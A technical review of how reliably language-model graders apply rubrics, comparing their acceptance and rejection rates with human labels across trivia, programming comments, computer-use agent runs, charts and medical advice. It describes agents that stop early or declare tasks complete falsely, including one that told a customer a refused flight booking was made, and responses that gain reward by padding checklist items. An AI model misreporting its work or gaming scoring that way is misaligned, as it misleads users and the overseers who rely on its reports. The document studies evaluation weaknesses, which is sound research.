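High overall agreement can hide very poor performance on penalties. Suppose one criterion in ten is a penalty criterion and its fault occurs in 30% of responses. Only 3% of all verdicts involve an actual fault, so a grader that missed every one could still agree with humans 97% of the time. A small spot check can also miss the problem. For Plesner and colleagues, two reviewers checked 50 HealthBench verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6 and found no errors. That result is compatible with an overall error rate of up to about 6%, and the sample presumably contained few actual faults.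 Teams that already have expert verdicts on each criterion, as Chen and colleagues do, could use them to calculate how often their grader misses faults.

### Faults that no criterion names

A fault can go unpunished even if the grader makes no mistakes, because the rubric may not mention it. Mahmoud and colleagues use two checks to separate grader errors from gaps in the rubric. They first give the same responses and criteria to stronger graders. If the stronger graders reject a criterion that the original grader accepted, Mahmoud and colleagues count this as the original grader's error. They then ask strong models to compare responses without a rubric. If those models prefer the response that scored lower on the rubric, the rubric may be missing something.

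*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example of a fault that the rubric omitted. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward. Adding a recommendation for an unwarranted, high-risk medical test changed the reward by +0.3 points, less than the roughly one-point change from a harmless paraphrase. No criterion prohibited the test, so even a grader with a TPR and TNR of 100% would have given no penalty.

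A rubric can also name a failure but give it too little weight. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where the comparison was possible, the criteria that the panel rated more necessary tended to carry less weight. A response then loses fewer points for failing a core criterion, and a more accurate grader wouldn't fix that either.

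### Outweighed deductions and failure clauses

Even a correctly applied penalty may not matter much, because the signed-weight score lets a response regain the lost points on other criteria. For example, if the grader wrongly accepts a merit worth 8 points, that cancels an 8-point deduction.

Suppose the rubric for the loan case has five merits worth 8 points each, plus the penalty of −8. An answer with three of the merits and the fault deserves 24 − 8 = 16 points. The lenient grader accepts 95% of merits that are present and 40% of those that are missing. On average, it credits 22.8 points for the three real merits and 6.4 for the two missing ones, then deducts 4.8 for the fault. The total is 24.4, slightly more than a clean answer with the same three merits deserves. Catching the fault every time would lower the total only to 21.2, because the grader would still give credit for missing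 merits.

Merits can also outweigh a fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that additive scoring suits medical advice badly for this reason. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may earn the same points as a reminder to drink fluids, which is much easier to produce. In the editing experiment, deleting the key advice from an answer lowered its score by 0.9 points, while naming an extra checklist item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3. A response could therefore omit its most important recommendation, add a medical term and score higher than before.

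The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups that match the phases of a task. In deciding how to handle a patient, for example, the phases are ruling out dangerous conditions, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go next. A group earns its points only if the response meets all its criteria, and avoiding a fault counts as meeting a penalty criterion. Each group's description ends with a failure clause, which names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the whole group no matter what else the response contains. A model writes these descriptions once, before training, and the grader then gives one verdict per group.

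Failure clauses can cover faults that the original criteria omitted. Under ProRubric, adding the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points, whereas it had raised the additive score by 0.3. With the original criteria grouped but not rewritten, and no clauses added, the same edit lowered the score by 1.4 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by 2.2 points instead of 0.9.

The benefit in training is less certain. Models trained with failure clauses scored 36.8 for the appropriateness of their medical answers, compared with 34.5 for models trained on the same groups without the clauses. This 2.3-point difference is smaller than the reported spread of ±2.7 across the three runs with clauses.

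A failure clause increases the points lost for a fault without making the fault easier to detect. Suppose a clause voids a group worth 24 points that the response would otherwise have earned. If a grader detects the failure 60% of the time and wrongly reports it in 5% of clean responses, the average gap between faulty and clean responses is 13.2 points. That is more than the 4.4 points from the ordinary 8-point penalty, but still only 55% of the intended 24. Each false alarm also takes 24 points from a clean response instead of 8. Because the groups' points are added together, a response that fails one group can still recover by doing well in the others.

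Grouping also changes the question the grader answers. "Yes" now means that the response has completed the phase and avoided the failure, so leniency and yes-saying both push the score up, as they do under the "fault absent" wording. The question also has several parts, whereas the rubric writers for PRBench and LexRubric deliberately tested one thing per criterion. A grader may credit a response that meets only some of the parts. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 verdicts in which a training grader had credited a criterion that all three stronger models rejected. In 36% of them, the response had met only some parts of a multi-part requirement.

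## Whole answers checked against human labels

The most direct way to find a grader's TPR and TNR is to give it complete pieces of work that people have already labelled, and count how often it accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones. Researchers have done this with trivia answers, comments on student programs, computer tasks and charts. Most of the graders they tested were lenient, some extremely so. A few were strict, and at least one was lenient on one task and strict on another.

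### Trivia answers

*Judging the Judges* deliberately uses an easy task, on the reasoning that a grader that fails an easy test deserves caution on a hard one. Nine models each answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with lists of accepted answers. Eleven language models then read each question, the accepted answers and the response, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". Three people labelled 1,200 of the answers and matched the majority label 98.5% of the time on average, so only one person labelled each of the rest. By these labels, 69.75% of the 3,600 answers were correct.

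The mixture model described earlier comes from this study, where c is P_c and p is P₊. The paper reports both for each grader, and the model's equations convert them to a TPR and a TNR. GPT-4 Turbo has a P_c of 0.87 and a P₊ of 0.69, so its TPR is 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.69 = 0.96, and its TNR is 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.31 = 0.91. The last column shows the average score each grader gave the nine models; the human average was 69.75%.

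| Grader | P_c | P₊ | TPR | TNR | Average score given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96.0% | 91.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 97.8% | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 98.7% | 88.3% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 95.9% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 96.6% | 77.4% | 74.4% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 99.7% | 66.3% | 79.4% |

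All six graders were lenient, but P₊ is a poor guide to how many wrong answers each one accepted. Llama-3 70B has a higher P₊ than Llama-2 13B, but it accepted only about 12% of wrong answers, compared with about 23% for Llama-2 13B. P₊ describes only the cases in which the grader supposedly isn't applying the criterion, and Llama-3 70B had half as many of those cases as Llama-2 13B.

The researchers check the model by showing that P_c correlates at 0.98 with Scott's pi, a measure of agreement beyond chance that resembles Cohen's kappa. This is a weak check because both numbers rise when a grader gets more cases right, so they would correlate whether or not graders fall back on a fixed guess.

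The table leaves out five graders because their published figures are inconsistent. A grader's average score can be calculated from its two rates and the true share of correct answers. For the six graders above, the calculated score is within about a point of the reported one, but for the other five it is off by 5 to 21 points. The gap is largest for JudgeLM-7B, a model trained specifically for grading. Its published P₊ of 0.19 would make it strict, with a TPR of 74%, a TNR of 94% and an average score of about 53%. Its reported average was 74.5%, higher than the humans' average. A P₊ of 0.81, which is 1 minus the published value, would imply an average of about 73%, so JudgeLM-7B was probably lenient like the rest.

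The paper also reports that the graders closest to human judgment tended to make more false rejections than false acceptances. GPT-4 Turbo did so even though it was twice as likely to be wrong on an incorrect answer, because more than twice as many answers were correct as incorrect. Of the 3,600 answers, 2,511 were correct and 1,089 were not. Rejecting 4% of the correct ones gives about 101 false rejections, and accepting 9% of the incorrect ones gives about 98 false acceptances. This explanation doesn't apply to the two third-generation Llama 70B graders. Both gave higher average scores than the humans did, which can only happen if false acceptances outnumber false rejections.

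Lenient graders could still rank the nine models well. Mistral 7B scored them about 10 points too high on average, but its ranking correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking. A program that only checked whether the response contained an accepted answer scored them about 15 points too low, and its ranking correlated at 0.99. Llama-2 70B's ranking correlated at 0.84.

Some of that trouble arose because a grader's error rate differed between the models being graded. The human labels put Llama-2 7B chat at 56.0% and Llama-2 13B chat at 56.5%. Llama-2 70B, as a grader, gave them 67.5% and 74.75%, which widened the gap from half a point to about seven. It must have accepted at least 73 of the 174 answers from the 13B model that the human labels marked wrong, and at least 46 of the 7B model's 176. It also accepted at least 21 of the 34 wrong answers from GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the nine models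 graded. A strong model's mistakes may be more plausible. But seven of the eleven graders scored the 13B model at least four points above the 7B model, so the human labels may also have been too strict on the 13B model.

### Programming comments, computer tasks and charts

Graders did far worse when they had no accepted answers to compare with. Jain and colleagues had graders decide whether a comment on a student's faulty program was valid, which meant working out what the program did, what the student had intended and whether the suggested fix would help. Human experts labelled 5,973 comments from six models. Only 453 were invalid: 362 made incorrect suggestions, and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the program.

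Most of the 14 graders were at least as lenient as the earlier example grader, which had a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. On these comments, that grader would wrongly reject about 221 valid ones and wrongly accept about 340 invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest of the 14, would wrongly reject about 894 valid comments and wrongly accept about 211 invalid ones. It was still lenient in relative terms, because it wrongly accepted 46.5% of invalid comments but wrongly rejected 16.2% of valid ones.

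The largest error any grader made in scoring one of the six models was nevertheless an underestimate. The experts judged 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid, while the graders' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. Because so few of the comments were invalid, a grader that accepted all of them would overestimate by only about 7 points, but a grader that rejected valid comments could be wrong by far more. Jain and colleagues then use voting and regression to correct the scores.

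A better balance of good and bad work makes the TNR easier to measure. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android by computer-use agents, which are models that operate software by clicking, typing or running commands. Three annotators labelled each run after going through every screenshot and action, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. About 43% of the runs had succeeded. Each of 27 graders then judged whether each run had succeeded, based on the task, the agent's written reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots.

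Averaged over the 27 graders, the TPR was about 93% and the TNR about 77%. The TPR was higher than the TNR for 23 of them. The best graders were close to balanced. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, accepted 91.1% of the successful runs and rejected 88.9% of the failed ones. At the other end, the small open model Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successful runs but rejected only 46.3% of the failed ones.

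The 27 graders span more than one generation and did the same task, so this study gives some evidence of change over time. GPT-4o rejected 69.0% of the failed runs, and the much newer GPT-5.5 rejected 87.8%. GPT-5.5 was stricter overall, since it also accepted slightly fewer of the successful runs (91.8% against 96.8%), but that 5-point loss is much smaller than its 18.8-point gain on failed runs.

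Sun and colleagues also report results on a harder subset of 284 runs, 198 of them failures. Claude Opus 4.8 fell to about 70% on both rates, and Qwen3-VL-30B rejected about 3 of the 198 failures. The subset is not representative, because most of its runs are ones the annotators had disagreed on, and the researchers raised the share of failures to expose graders that a convincing record can fool.

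*ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 graders on charts that models had drawn by writing code. In 315 cases the model was supposed to reproduce an existing chart, and in 335 to edit one as instructed. Five expert annotators marked each result "accept" or "reject", with almost equal numbers of each. The instructions already pushed the graders hard towards strictness by describing the grader as a strict quality specialist, listing four conditions that the chart had to meet, and telling it to reject any chart with new visual defects.

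Most graders were lenient anyway. On editing, the average TPR was 81.7% and the average TNR 41.8%, and 22 of the 26 graders had a higher TPR than TNR. On reproduction, 18 of 25 did. (The count leaves out Qwen2-VL-72B, whose printed reproduction results duplicate its scores from a different test. The rates of two or three other models don't quite match their stated accuracy.) DeepSeek-VL accepted every reproduced chart. The researchers later found that worked examples helped only some graders.

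| Study | Work graded | Truly good | Grader | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Programming comments | 92% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Computer tasks | 43% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | Computer tasks | 43% | GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Computer tasks | 43% | Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Edited charts | 49% | Gemini 3 Pro | 95.1% | 64.0% |
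| Wu and colleagues | Edited charts | 49% | GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 69.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | Edited charts | 49% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.7% | 35.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | Reproduced charts | 50% | Gemini 3 Pro | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | Reproduced charts | 50% | GPT-5.2 | 64.7% | 83.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | Reproduced charts | 50% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.1% | 56.1% |

### Strict graders

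In the table for charts, GPT-5.2 is lenient on edits and strict on reproductions. The charts came from similar sources and the same kind of annotators labelled them, so the difference presumably comes from what the grader is asked to check. A reproduction should match the original chart, so any visible difference counts against it. When checking an edit, the grader has to ignore the change the user asked for and look for others. Another model, Seed1.6-VL, was strict on both tasks. On reproductions, it accepted 57.0% of the good ones and rejected 83.7% of the bad ones.

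Some graders that seemed strict didn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Molmo, a small open model, rejected every reproduced chart, while DeepSeek-VL accepted every one. Averaging two such models would give a TPR and a TNR of 50% each, the same as an unbiased coin toss. An average across many graders can therefore hide strong leans in both directions.

On computer tasks, four of the 27 graders rejected failed runs more reliably than they accepted successful ones. For three of them, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two rates were within about 6 points. The fourth and strictest accepted 73.0% of the successes and rejected 92.2% of the failures. None of the four was a weak model by the study's standards, so low ability alone doesn't explain their strictness. GPT-5-mini, which is closely related to GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, was clearly lenient.

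*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* is a small study aimed at reducing false acceptances, but its grader answered no most of the time. It proposes RubricForge, which rewrites a grader's instructions after showing a model the cases the grader got wrong. The labels come from software instead of people. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for shops and airlines, a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. The test set contained 62 runs, of which 10 had succeeded and 52 had failed. Qwen2.5-7B graded all of them under three sets of instructions.

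| Instructions | Successes accepted (of 10) | Failures accepted (of 52) | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 2 | 9 | 20% | 83% |
| RubricForge | 2 | 6 | 20% | 88% |
| Generic plus four examples | 3 | 17 | 30% | 67% |

With the generic instructions, the grader passed 17% of the failed runs and 20% of the successful ones, so it could barely tell them apart. It made 9 false passes and 8 false fails, but it was far more likely to fail a good run than to pass a bad one. The software around the grader recorded unreadable replies as fails, so any such replies added to this strictness.

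With RubricForge, the number of over-credited runs fell from 9 to 6. The paper describes this as over-crediting about half as often, but the drop is one third, and a difference of three runs is well within chance. The estimate of the true positive rate is even weaker, because it rests on 10 successes, of which 2 were accepted. The actual rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

On a second benchmark, WebShop, in which agents buy products to match a description, the same small model passed 23 of 47 failed runs (49%) with the generic instructions and 22 with RubricForge's. With the generic instructions on τ-bench, it passed 17% of failed runs overall, but the rate differed between 7 of 16 failed airline runs and only 2 of 36 failed shop runs.

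### Partly right work

The grading models missed some types of error much more often than others. *Judging the Judges* sorted 900 answers from one of the models being graded by type of error. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were under-specified. Llama-3 70B caught 96.6% and 23.3%. For example, a model asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey might reply "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth". The human labellers counted this as wrong because it doesn't say which Edward or which Mary.

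The labellers' written guidelines count "December" as wrong if the accepted answer is "December 20", though plenty of human teachers would accept it. The prompt printed in the paper for its main evaluation doesn't include this rule. It only has the grader judge whether the response is correct, given the accepted answers. Some of the measured leniency may therefore come from graders not having been told the labellers' standard. When the researchers added the guidelines to the prompt, the three best graders agreed with humans only slightly more often, and the others agreed less often. Those figures cover all answers, so they don't show how many more under-specified answers the graders marked wrong.

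In a simpler test, the researchers replaced every response with "Yes" or with "Sure", which were never right. Llama-2 70B accepted a significant number of these. The researchers suggest that a response unrelated to the question may confuse a grader into marking one of the accepted answers instead, which would indeed be correct. Some graders also rejected responses copied word for word from the accepted answers, which a bias towards approval can't explain.

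On computer tasks, Sun and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the wrong verdicts came from accepting unfinished work. They had a strong model sort the errors by type, and people re-checked its decisions. They also say this was the most common error for every grader. That fits the rates of most graders well, but it can't be true of the strictest one, whose rates imply about 119 false rejections and only 45 false acceptances of any kind.

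Sun and colleagues attribute this to graders relying on the agent's own account. An agent that stops early often ends by declaring the task complete. To find out what the verdicts depended on, they removed parts of the input. Without the agent's written reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the grader received moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5–7% of verdicts, no more than changed when the same grader ran twice with some randomness.

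This shows that graders rely heavily on the text, but not quite that the text makes them lenient, because removing the text also removes the record of what the agent did, including evidence of failure. A more direct test would delete only the closing claim of success and check whether the TNR rises.

The airline runs in τ-bench contain clear examples of a grader accepting a confident claim despite evidence against it. In one, the booking system refused a reservation because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that it had booked the flight. The generic grader passed the run even though the refusal was in the record it had read, while the RubricForge version failed it.

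Chart graders made a similar mistake even with no agent to mislead them. One instruction was to move the legend to the top left corner. In the edited chart, the legend was there but covered a bar and its labels. Gemini 3 Pro accepted the edit because the legend had moved. Like the under-specified Tudor answer, the chart was mostly right, and the grader seems to have stopped checking once it found the part that was right.

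### Label errors and missing verdicts

A measured TNR could be too low because labellers marked good work as bad and the grader rightly accepted it. This is a real danger when faults are rare, because a small share of mistakes among thousands of good items can outnumber a few hundred bad ones. But an implausible number of labels would have to be wrong to explain the results on programming comments. If 100 of the 453 "invalid" labels were wrong, a grader with a measured TNR of 25% and a TPR of 96% would have a true TNR of about 31%. For its true TNR to be 80%, about 328 of the labels would have to be wrong.

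Wu and colleagues had ten computer science students re-judge their charts. The students agreed with the experts on 95.6% of reproductions and 89.3% of edits. Even if the students were right in every disagreement, and the disagreements fell evenly on good and bad charts, a perfect grader would have a measured TNR of about 89% on edits, far above the average grader's 41.8%. Label errors of this size matter much more for graders with a high TNR. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 88.9% of failed computer runs, and some of the other 11% may well be runs that the annotators mislabeled.

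Sampling error is modest for the larger studies. With 453 invalid comments, a measured TNR of 25% is uncertain by about 4 points either way, or somewhat more because several comments can concern the same program. The effect of missing verdicts is harder to estimate. About 9.7% of the verdicts that Jain and colleagues collected had no usable label, mostly because the grader's output didn't match the required format. If this happened more often on invalid comments, the reported TNR could be too high or too low. Six of the 14 graders also wrote some of the labelled comments, and if they favoured their own comments, that would lower their TNR.

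None of these rates transfers safely to a new task. GPT-5.2 leaned toward yes on one kind of chart and toward no on another, and Qwen2.5-7B's false acceptance rate nearly tripled between two kinds of agent run. Each study also covers only one sort of work, and the tests differ in so many ways (the presence of an accepted answer, the length of the material, the share of bad work, the rules for labelling) that comparing them can't isolate the cause of leniency. The figures for trivia and programming comments also come from models that developers have since replaced. Someone who plans to use a current grader on, say, legal summaries would learn more from testing it on a few hundred labelled summaries, including plenty of bad ones, than from any of these tables.

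The graders in these studies had to choose between labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", "valid" and "invalid", or "accept" and "reject", so a bias towards the word "yes" can't explain their verdicts. But the favourable label was always the affirmative one, and in the trivia and chart prompts it also came first, so we can't tell leniency from a general tendency to affirm or to pick the first option.

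## Single criteria checked against human labels

Grading by single criteria might reduce missed faults and leniency, because each criterion names what to check, whereas a grader judging a whole answer must work out what could be wrong with it. The best graders make few lenient or strict errors on single criteria, at least when the criteria are clear. The remaining errors have no common direction, since some graders are lenient, some are strict, and some are lenient on one kind of work and strict on another.

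### Research reports and coding logs

In each of Peng and colleagues' 2,458 cases, the grader reads one research report or coding log and decides whether it meets one criterion. The correct answer is yes in 39% of the 1,615 research cases and 83% of the 843 coding cases. The researchers first removed criteria that called for a subjective preference, depended on missing information or combined several independent conditions, so the remaining criteria are probably clearer than those in everyday use.

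Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding logs, with 89.4%. Each figure is an average over four kinds of criterion. The two groups of human labellers averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels. These human scores are biased upward, because a label became final whenever both groups agreed on it.

Balanced accuracy limits how far a grader can lean towards yes or no, though it doesn't show which way the grader leans. At 94.7%, the two error rates add up to 10.6 points, so Gemini's average TNR on research reports can't be below about 89%, even if all its errors were false acceptances. On coding logs, the minimum is about 79% for GPT-5.4 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.7. By comparison, most graders of programming comments had a TNR near 25%. The limit is much looser for weaker models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6% on research reports,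 close to chance, so its average TNR could be as low as about 3%.

Peng and colleagues read the strongest graders' errors to learn more about their direction, and found two main types. In one, partial satisfaction, the grader accepts a report that meets only part of the criterion. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test and its treatment of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead, although the prompt had told graders to answer no if the report only partially addressed the criterion.

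In requirement expansion, the grader adds a condition that the criterion doesn't contain. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a report that described GitHub's filters for catching matches with public code because the report never explicitly called the filters a necessary safeguard, although the prompt allowed any wording with the same meaning. Requirement expansion leads to false rejections and partial satisfaction to false acceptances, so whether a grader is too strict or too lenient overall depends on which it does more often.

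Three of the best graders differed in this respect, and none behaved in quite the same way on both kinds of work.

| Grader | Coding logs | Research reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Strict: often treats optional or untriggered conditions as required | More permissive: often accepts partial reasoning or near matches |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Permissive: sometimes overlooks missing steps | More permissive still, with the same errors as GPT-5.4 |
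| Claude Opus 4.7 | Permissive: sometimes overlooks missing steps | Strict about details of fact and format |

These descriptions come from reading the graders' errors, not from separate TPRs and TNRs, so base rates could make them misleading. On the coding logs, so many criteria are truly met that a grader with equal error rates would make almost five false rejections for every false acceptance. On the research reports, it would make about three false acceptances for every two false rejections. Such a grader would therefore look strict on coding and permissive on research, as GPT-5.4 did. Claude Opus 4.7 changed in the opposite direction, so its change is harder to attribute to base rates.

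The instructions may also partly explain GPT-5.4's strictness on coding logs. The prompt defined success as clearly following the requirement, and failure as clearly violating it or not following it "when it should apply". If a rule says to run the tests after any change to the database code, and the agent never touches that code, neither definition quite fits. A grader that looks for evidence of the tests will find none and answer "fail".

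The three graders often failed on different cases. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs, and Peng and colleagues conclude that errors depend more on the grader than on how hard the criterion is. The overlap is still larger than chance would produce, so some criteria do seem to be hard for several graders. If overlap means the errors two graders share as a fraction of all the errors either made, two unrelated graders that were each wrong on 8% of cases would overlap by about 4%.

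### Disputed instructions

*RubricEval* tests whether graders can tell if a response followed a specific instruction, such as listing books from oldest to newest. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the 2,034 easy cases but only 56.0% on the 1,452 hard ones, so its discrimination (TPR + TNR − 1) fell from 0.69 to 0.12.

How the researchers chose and labelled the cases affects these scores. Four models first judged every criterion for a response in a single pass, and the researchers dropped the criteria on which all four agreed. The same models then judged the disputed criteria one at a time, and the cases where they now agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, judged the rest, and the cases where those two agreed became the hard set. The labels are therefore mostly the verdicts of other models. People checked 160 of the labels and agreed with 85%.

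The test isn't neutral for a model that helped choose the cases or set the labels. o3 had the best score on the hard set, 84.8%, but it had helped label that set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, but it was one of the four models whose disagreements defined the hard set, so its mistakes were more likely to be included. GPT-4o had neither role, so its low score is easier to trust.

That score doesn't show whether GPT-4o was lenient. For overall performance, *RubricEval* gives balanced accuracy and macro-F1, which treat yes and no alike.

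In a side experiment, three graders scored the same responses from one small model on CFBench, a set of Chinese instructions with many constraints. When they judged all the criteria together without writing out their reasoning, GPT-4o passed 80% and GPT-5.1 passed 55%. Without human labels, we can't tell whether GPT-4o was too lenient, GPT-5.1 was too strict, or both. When the graders reasoned about each criterion separately, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. The highest score fell and the lowest rose, so checking criteria separately didn't make every grader stricter.

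Judging one criterion at a time also appeared to make graders more accurate. With written reasoning, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy rose from 70.4% on whole checklists to 82.2% on single criteria. Part of that gain comes from how the easy set was labelled, because GPT-4.1 was one of the four models whose one-at-a-time verdicts supplied the labels. Peng and colleagues' test doesn't have this problem, because people labelled their cases. On coding logs, every grader they tried lost accuracy when judging four or five criteria in one call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five. On the much shorter research reports, the losses were mostly small.

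### Chemistry answers and medical advice

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report separate error rates for single criteria in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They took 819 cases from RiceChem, where teaching assistants had marked students' long answers to chemistry questions against checklists, and 406 from HealthBench, where two to five physicians had judged whether a chatbot's reply met each criterion. Three fast, inexpensive models graded every case, one criterion at a time. The TPRs and TNRs below follow from the published error rates.

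| Grader | Chemistry: TPR | Chemistry: TNR | Medical: TPR | Medical: TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.2% | 69.9% | 59.6% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 78.9% | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.8% | 69.6% | 76.6% | 76.1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna was slightly lenient when grading chemistry and very strict when grading medicine. It passed 61.7% of the criteria on the chemistry answers, compared with 59.5% for the teaching assistants, and 39.9% on the medical replies, compared with 53.7% for the physicians. Someone who checked this grader on chemistry and then used it on medical advice would have understated the chatbots' scores by about 14 percentage points.

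DeepSeek was lenient on chemistry and even-handed on medicine. Gemini leaned slightly towards no on chemistry and slightly towards yes on medicine, but with samples of this size, those gaps of 3 to 5 points could be due to chance. Luna's 23-point gap on the medical replies is too large to be due to chance.

DeepSeek made 51 false rejections and 45 false acceptances on the medical replies, at almost identical rates of 23.4% and 23.9%. Rao and Callison-Burch describe it as leaning slightly towards no, but the difference in counts comes from the base rate.

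Luna and Gemini had the same discrimination on chemistry, 0.53, even though one leaned towards yes and the other slightly towards no. Their d′ values, which measure how well a grader separates good work from bad, are also nearly equal, at about 1.5. The simplest explanation is that they are equally able but have different thresholds for saying yes. Such differences may also explain why an instruction to be strict helped some of Peng and colleagues' graders and hurt others.

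Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Both leaned towards yes in chemistry and medicine. On the full RiceChem collection of 8,392 cases, Jev wrongly accepted 1,226 and wrongly rejected 396.

Jev's leniency depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question. When they sent only the text of the criterion, Jev wrongly accepted 61.1% of the unmet chemistry criteria. When they added an instruction to determine whether the student's answer satisfied the criterion, with definitions of yes and no, false acceptances fell to 34.9% and false rejections stayed at about 10%.

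One chemistry criterion may show why. After a label identifying the sentence of the explanation it belongs to, it reads "any additional energy becomes kinetic energy". On its own, this looks like a claim about physics, and a model could answer yes because the claim is true, whatever the student wrote. Adding the instruction raised Jev's accuracy on this criterion by 43 points, so some of what looks like leniency may be a misunderstanding of the question. The same instruction did not reduce false acceptances on the medical replies, which stayed at about 31%.

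### Opposite leans within one task

A grader can be too lenient on one criterion and too strict on another when grading the same work. Rao and Callison-Burch had Jev check 72 replies from conversations in which the speaker usually had a fact to work into the chat. Jev wrongly marked 17 replies as understandable and 16 as not using the knowledge supplied. These errors made up nearly all its mistakes on the two criteria.

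The two errors almost cancelled out in the average. Over all 364 yes/no verdicts on dialogue, Jev's verdict was yes 74.2% of the time and the human raters' was yes 74.7% of the time. An evaluator who compared only those two figures would conclude that Jev had no lean. But if a developer dropped the question about knowledge and kept the one about clarity, the grader would be lenient.

The two criteria call for different kinds of judgment, which may explain the split, though nobody has tested this. Models can make sense of garbled or ambiguous sentences, so a model may grade a reply as clear when a person finds it confusing. Whether a reply uses a fact depends partly on how loose a connection counts, and a literal reading will miss an indirect use.

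Language models can also grade more harshly than people. In the same study, Rao and Callison-Burch had the three language-model graders rate essays, dialogues and other texts on scales of three to five levels. On six of the seven sets of material, all three gave lower ratings on average than people did. For essays by learners of English, rated from 1 to 5, Luna rated about one level lower than people did and Gemini about half a level lower.

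The top level for those essays was labeled "native-like facility", a phrase the essays' original scoring guide used only for overall quality. A grader that took it literally would seldom award a 5. More generally, Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the graders' criteria didn't include. They proposed this after seeing the errors and haven't tested it, and the Decider, which read the same text, wasn't as harsh on all the sets. Still, the low ratings show that a model can be harsh when rating how good something is, even if it is lenient when judging whether something is present.

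### When the label is in doubt

People disagree about single criteria too, and on medical advice they disagree often. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to the Japanese health system. Two physicians independently judged whether a commercial model's response met each criterion. They gave the same verdict on 75.6% of the 911 items they both judged, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. A group that included physicians then settled the disagreements, and the final set had 997 labels.

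All nine grader configurations agreed with the final labels better than the two physicians had agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the graders are better judges than physicians, because discussion had removed much of the noise from the final labels, while each physician was compared with another physician's first verdict.

Noise of that size can make a grader look lenient. If each physician errs independently and is equally likely to err in either direction, an agreement rate of 75.6% means that each is wrong about 14% of the time. Judged against one such physician's labels, on work that truly meets 80% of the criteria, a perfect grader would seem to have a TPR of 96% and a TNR of only 60%. The TNR is low because many of the physician's "not met" labels are on criteria that the work meets. If the work failed most of the criteria, the same noise would make the perfect grader look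 strict.

However, label noise can't explain the differences between graders on HealthBench. About 54% of those criteria were met, so random errors would lower TPR and TNR by nearly the same amount. All three graders were compared with the same labels, yet Luna rejected 40% of the met criteria and Gemini 19%, so at most one of the two can match the physicians' standard.

A grader's lean could also come from consistently applying a different standard than the human labelers do. One of Peng and colleagues' criteria required a coding agent to read a file before editing it. The agent created a file and then edited it without opening it again. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted this because the agent already had the file's contents. This was a false acceptance according to the human label, which follows the rule's wording, but many programmers would agree with Gemini because its verdict fits the rule's likely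 purpose.

A criterion can also be wrong. In one HealthBench conversation about chest pain, the original rubric gave 9 points for advice to call an ambulance on one of the Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues translated the rubric into Japanese without adapting it, and none of 54 responses met this criterion. When they changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of them met it. A grader that had accepted "call 119" under the translated rubric would have counted as lenient, though the advice was correct for a patient in Japan. More than a third of the problems they fixed during quality control came from the original HealthBench rubrics, including one that deducted 8 points for desirable first aid.

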